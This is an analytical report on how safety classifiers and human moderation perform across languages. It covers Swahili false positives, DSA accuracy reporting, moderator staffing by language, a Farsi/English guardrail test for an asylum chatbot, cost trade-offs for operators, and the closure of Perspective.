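The Swahili conversations were machine translations of 500 safe conversations from the familiar test set. The system with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them, because the guard's safety training data was almost entirely in English. In one sense the detector was working correctly, since a guard is less reliable in languages that are rare in its training data. But if the operator blocks whatever the detector flags, people who write in under-represented languages lose access to the service.

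The overall false positive rate could hide this. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's users write in Swahili and the rest in English. The system would flag about 3 per cent of all harmless conversations, which may seem tolerable, but two thirds of those false alarms would be for conversations in Swahili.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut its false positive rate in Swahili from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent without reducing recall on the new failures. That is still several times the rate for familiar English conversations. The added examples were translations of the same kind as the test conversations, so the detector may need more examples to handle real users who mix Swahili with English or write in slang. Someone who reads the language also has to confirm that the examples are harmless.

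The guard alone flagged no harmless Swahili, but that does not show that it works in Swahili. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, and a guard that passed everything in Swahili would get the same result. Once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, it may also stop flagging harmful Swahili, leaving only the guard to catch it. Translating conversations in unfamiliar languages or sending them to a moderator would be safer than blocking them.

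Some tests of unfamiliarity detectors cannot reveal this problem. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on safe English text and report that it works consistently in more than 14 languages. On toxic prompts in languages from Korean to Turkish, the better version had a ROC-AUC of about 0.98. But the safe texts in these tests came from the researchers' held-out collection, not from harmless prompts in each language. A detector that flagged everything in Korean would have done very well on the Korean test. The detector did equally well on toxic English, so it was not just recognising foreign languages, but its false positive rate on harmless Korean remains unknown.

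A filter may flag a dialect because the dialect is unfamiliar or because the filter has learned to associate it with harm. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, offers a useful way to separate these causes. The researchers add random typos to a standard English prompt until it differs from the original as much as the dialect version does, as measured by a separate model's embeddings. If the filter still flags the dialect version more often than the one with typos, unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference.

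### Which test reveals which shift

Most tests that need no target labels detect only changes in the texts or in the classifier's scores. Detecting concept shift requires people who know the local norms or the new policy.

| Test | New target labels? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell source from target | No | Covariate shift, but not whether it affects accuracy |
| Average thresholded confidence | No | Lost accuracy, if confidence is still a good guide to mistakes |
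| Leave one dataset out | No, but several labelled datasets | The likely loss on new data, with all causes combined |
| Perplexity or Mahalanobis distance | No | Individual texts unlike the training data |
| Track average scores and the share flagged | No | Prior or covariate shift, without separating them |
| Flip rate | No | Sensitivity to added context |
| Paired translations | No, if the original labels still apply | The effect of language, with the content held constant |
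| Label a random sample, as in HateDay | Yes | Prior shift, and the precision and recall to expect in use |
| Have people label the same texts under the old and new norms or policies | Yes | Concept shift |

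## What this means for a guardrail used in many countries

Companies often run one classifier, with one cut-off, for all their users. If the classifier handles a language badly, it blocks more harmless messages from people who write in that language and lets through more of the abuse aimed at them.

Suppose a messaging app carries a million messages in each of two languages, A and B, and 1 per cent in each are harmful. (All the figures in this example are invented.) At the shared cut-off, the classifier has a recall of 85 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent in language A, compared with 50 per cent and 6 per cent in language B.

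| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 8,500 | 5,000 |
| Harmful messages missed | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,800 | 59,400 |
| Precision | 30% | 8% |

Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would have an average of one flagged in language A and three in language B.

As in the Swahili example in the previous section, this gap might not show in the app's overall figures if few of its messages were in language B.

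### What platforms report in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation in each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' first reports in a compulsory common format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it describes in one place as covering 22 languages and in another as reporting by country. Country figures are a poor substitute because a single figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German.

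The platforms' overall figures are also hard to interpret. These are some of them:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Facebook can miss about half of the harmful content and still report an accuracy of 1.00 because nearly all content is harmless. If YouTube's three figures for user content describe the same sample, about 1.1 per cent of that sample was harmful, and a filter that passed everything would have had almost exactly the same accuracy as YouTube's.

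A platform can calculate recall only for harmful content it knows about. X's recall of 0.99 may therefore mean that its systems caught nearly all the harmful content in some internal test set, rather than on X as a whole. Trujillo and colleagues also question whether YouTube's figures for user content and adverts are comparable.

Two other official sources give figures on mistaken removals, but neither breaks them down by language. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta says that over 90 per cent of its removals on Facebook and over 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, worldwide. The European Commission says that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Act. Users are more likely to appeal when they think a decision was wrong, so the error rate for all decisions is probably lower.

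### Moderators by language

Human moderators matter most for abuse that depends on language. Based on counts in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated removals made up 99 per cent of posts removed for spam in the EU in the first half of 2025, and 94 per cent of those removed for nudity and sexual activity. The automated share was 49 per cent for hateful conduct, 15 per cent for bullying and harassment, and 11 per cent for violence and incitement.

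Few moderators speak the smaller languages. In November 2023, Dutch News reported that one of X's 2,294 moderators worldwide was proficient in Dutch. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used reports from 2023 and 2024 to compare the number of moderators for each language with the amount of content in it. For the same amount of content, languages spoken mainly in the Global South, such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, had on average 55 per cent as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5 per cent as many on X. About 16 million X users in the EU had no moderator for their national language, according to a summary of the study.

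These counts are approximate. They do not show how many posts each moderator reviews, and X's report for late 2025 lists more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Staffing has also changed since then. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its March 2026 report and the next one.

### Separating classifier errors from staffing and policy

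Abuse in Arabic may stay online because the classifier missed it or because no one was available to review the post after it was flagged. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with a simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They used 540,000 labelled tweets from the day in September 2022 that HateDay covers. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to be gone than comparable neutral ones, while scams were 29 points more likely.

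In the simulation, a classifier ranked new tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and moderators reviewed them from the top. The classifier for each language stayed the same while the number of moderators varied. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, moderators prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate across six languages. They made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

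More moderators would have helped in every language. Preventing 80 per cent of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages studied, 7.9 per cent. The researchers conclude that hate persisted because of how the company spent its money, not because of technical limits.

Preventing most exposure to harmful tweets would take an estimated 1,000 or so moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the Arabic classifier ranked tweets less accurately. Better classifiers would therefore make adequate staffing much cheaper. These estimates depend on assumptions about wages and review speed, and they use likes and other early engagement as a stand-in for exposure.

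#### Four languages in the Global South

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares studies of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. The center surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company staff and researchers. Of the Tamil respondents, 58 per cent said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42 per cent for Quechua, 41 per cent for Maghrebi Arabic and 22 per cent for Kiswahili. These figures are not error rates, since some removals were presumably correct and people may not know when a platform has restricted their posts.

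The interviews are more useful for identifying causes. Some of the problems come from classifiers. Language researchers said that training data contains too few examples of how people write online, such as Arabic in Latin letters, Tamil mixed with English, or Sheng, a fast-changing form of Kiswahili that young people use. Some Quechua speakers post in Quechua when they expect a platform to remove the same message in Spanish. If the Quechua version stays up, the cause could be a classifier failure or a lack of Quechua-speaking moderators.

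Other problems come from staffing. Contractors assign Gulf Arabic posts to Tunisian moderators, and mostly Kenyan teams review Tanzanian posts. Moderators reported handling 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. Some moderators reviewing Tamil posts received English machine translations without being told the original language.

A third group of problems comes from policy, and neither a better classifier nor more staff would solve them. Tamil users said that platforms did not act on caste-based harassment because the American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. A moderator who applied such a policy correctly would leave the abuse online.

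#### Conflicts

These causes are harder to separate in conflict settings. Elswah and colleagues write that moderation failures have at times led to violence, citing Myanmar, Tigray and the Israel–Palestine conflict. In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia say that harmful posts left online in languages other than English have fuelled violence and even genocide. They add that American companies have responded to criticism by deploying multilingual language models.

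Maghrebi Arabic speakers described the opposite error during the war in Gaza. They said that platforms often removed or hid posts about the war. Some used a watermelon emoji instead of the word "Palestine" to avoid this.

These accounts are evidence that moderation failed, but they do not measure how much classifiers contributed. A user whose post disappears usually cannot tell whether a classifier misread it, a moderator made a mistake or a rule banned it. Elswah and colleagues recommend that platforms tell users whether a person or an automated tool made the decision, and whether the tool was trained on the language of the post.

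### An asylum chatbot in English and Farsi

Chatbot guardrails can also treat languages differently. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, the company Mozilla.ai describes a small test that combined work by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani. The researchers wrote 30 asylum scenarios in English and translated them into Farsi. One is a question about whether an Iranian asylum seeker's parents can send money in cryptocurrency despite sanctions.

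Three chatbots each answered all 60 prompts, giving 180 answers. Three guardrails then judged each answer under the same policy, once with the policy written in English and once with it in Farsi. FlowJudge and Glider gave scores on five-point scales, and GPT-5 nano, a general language model, decided whether the answer complied. The table shows how often the judgement changed with the policy's language. For FlowJudge and Glider, it counts only changes of at least two points.

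| Guardrail | Changed judgements |
|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 3 of 180 |
| GPT-5 nano (average of three runs) | 27 of 180 |
| Glider | 78 of 180 |

Some of these changes may be random, because language models can give different answers to the same input. The researchers ran FlowJudge and Glider only once and do not report how often any guardrail's judgement changed when the policy's language stayed the same.

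FlowJudge was stable partly because it gave nearly every answer a high score. One of the researchers, who speaks Farsi and has experience of refugee issues, also scored the answers and rated each chatbot lower in Farsi than in English. Under the English policy, FlowJudge rated two of the three chatbots higher in Farsi. An operator relying on FlowJudge could have concluded that those two chatbots gave better answers in Farsi, when the researcher had found them worse.

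Glider was stricter than the human scorer, but in five of six comparisons its average scores were closer to the human ones under the English policy than under the Farsi one. That agrees with UbuntuGuard, where most guards did better with an English policy. GPT-5 nano was an exception, rejecting 29 answers under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one, while the human scores implied only 7 rejections. The test had one human scorer and one pair of languages, so it shows that a policy's language can matter but not which language an operator should choose.

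The test also revealed a problem that translation would not fix. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for most travellers, so a general safety policy would probably allow it, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest. The guardrails also judged whether legal information was correct without being able to look it up. The chatbots gave inconsistent deadlines for appealing against a rejected asylum claim in Italy, but FlowJudge described answers as factual and fully compliant.

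Mozilla.ai therefore gave guardrails access to tools such as web search and demonstrated them in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. According to *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), 35 participants chose scenarios and policies and compared guardrails with and without tools. The verdicts agreed 90 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run and GPT-5 nano averaged 0.2, so a guardrail that has a search tool may not use it. In one case, a search revealed a factual error, which lowered the verdict from pass to borderline. Mozilla.ai calls such tools vital, but this was a demonstration, and the post does not report which of the differing verdicts were correct.

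### Comparing the operating choices

An operator that finds a gap between languages has several options. The table lists their main costs and the errors they leave.

| Choice | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Local test set | Native speakers' time | All of them, until the operator acts on the results |
| Separate cut-off for each language | A labelled sample in each language | Those due to poor ranking |
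| Translation before classification | Computing and delay for every message | Lost slang and insults, and differences in norms |
| Local policies | Local experts, and several sets of rules to maintain | Anything the classifier cannot recognise, and unfair local rules |
| Human review | Permanent staff for each language | Harm that the classifier never flagged, and reviewers' own mistakes |

**Local test sets** come first because the other choices depend on knowing where the errors are. Measuring false alarms takes fairly little labelling. In language B, about 2,200 randomly chosen harmless messages would give the false positive rate to within 1 percentage point. Measuring recall to within 5 points takes about 380 harmful messages, and if 1 per cent of messages are harmful, native speakers would have to read about 38,000 random messages to find them. An operator can reduce this work by sampling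 high-scoring messages more heavily and correcting for that in the calculation, but it must still sample some low-scoring messages to find the harm that the classifier misses.

**Separate cut-offs** add almost nothing to running costs, but they cannot make language B as safe as language A. These estimates again assume that the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising B's cut-off until its false positive rate matched A's 2 per cent would cut false alarms from 59,400 to 19,800 but raise misses from 5,000 to about 6,900. Lowering it until recall matched A's 85 per cent would cut misses to 1,500 but raise false alarms to about 300,000. A policy of "equal treatment" therefore has to specify which error rate should be equal, and speakers of B will still face a higher rate of the other error.

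Translation can reduce both misses and false alarms. If it raised B's recall to 75 per cent and lowered its false positive rate to 3 per cent, B would have 2,500 misses and 29,700 false alarms. The earlier tests showed that translating first often works better than classifying the original text, though not always where good local training data exists. Translating for human reviewers is riskier. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports that English-speaking reviewers judged translated Mandarin posts differently from native speakers.

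**Local policies** are the only choice in the table that directly addresses differences in norms. TikTok uses them for some topics, according to moderators interviewed by Elswah and colleagues. Its rules allowed videos about khat, a stimulant plant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania. A video of a woman in short sleeves could stay up if it came from Tunisia but not from a Gulf country.

The second example also illustrates the main objection to local policies, that they can help enforce restrictions some local people want to challenge. Companies with one global policy told the researchers that it makes government interference harder. Local rules are also hard to apply, and moderators said they often forgot which rule belonged to which region. A reasonable compromise is to keep one global policy for threats, exploitation and similar harms, and to add local definitions of slurs and protected groups,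 such as castes. This would protect more people without adopting every local taboo.

**Human review** takes longest where the classifier is least accurate. At 700 to 1,000 items a day, reviewing all the flagged messages in the example would take 28 to 40 working days in language A and 64 to 92 in language B. Despite the extra time, reviewers in B would find only 5,000 harmful messages, compared with 8,500 in A. They could correct the 59,400 false alarms but would not see the 5,000 harmful messages that the classifier failed to flag.

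JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them content from their own countries. Elswah and colleagues doubt that this approach would be easy to use at a much larger scale.

For language B, the operator should probably stop blocking messages automatically, because only about one flag in 13 is correct. It could then test translation on local examples and send the highest-scoring messages to native speakers. If it cannot afford reviewers who speak B, adjusting the cut-off will only change which users the errors affect.

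### What "supported" means

Providers often list the languages they support (18 for Perspective, nine for NVIDIA's guard model and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, seven for Detoxify), but this does not guarantee equal accuracy across those languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With a cut-off of 0.7 for both languages, a guardrail using these scores would block the English insult and pass the Hindi one.

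An app may offer its menus in a language without moderating content in that language. In the staffing study, X offered its interface in Greek, Czech and Romanian but reported no moderators for them. An operator should ask a provider for precision, recall and false positive rates in each language, and whether the test texts were written in that language or translated from English.

### When a shared classifier changes or closes

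Perspective still runs in early December 2026, but only until the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February, so new projects can no longer adopt Perspective. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Research that used Perspective had problems even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A researcher who compared a new model's score with an older published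 one could therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat such a check on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to make comparisons on those texts. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available.

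A shared classifier also passes its mistakes on to language models trained on data it filtered. Perspective flags harmless African American English too often, so developers who use it to filter training data remove too much of that dialect. If they also use Perspective to test the resulting language model, the test cannot detect this loss.

The immediate risk for a product is that its old cut-off will block a different set of comments on the new classifier. If a news site blocks comments that score above 0.8 on Perspective, the same cut-off on its replacement might block the same number overall but fewer in English and many more in Arabic. Before Perspective closes, the site can run both classifiers on a sample of comments in each language and have native speakers label the comments on which the classifiers disagree. Choosing the replacement that agrees most with Perspective would be a mistake,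 because it would favor a classifier that copies Perspective's errors.

Other hosted services carry the same risk. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a model name that always refers to the latest version, so the model can change without any action by the operator. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with published weights and clear version numbers, which an operator can keep running after the developer stops maintaining them. Such a model stays the same while slang and local politics change, so the operator has to pay for new test data and retraining in every language it serves.
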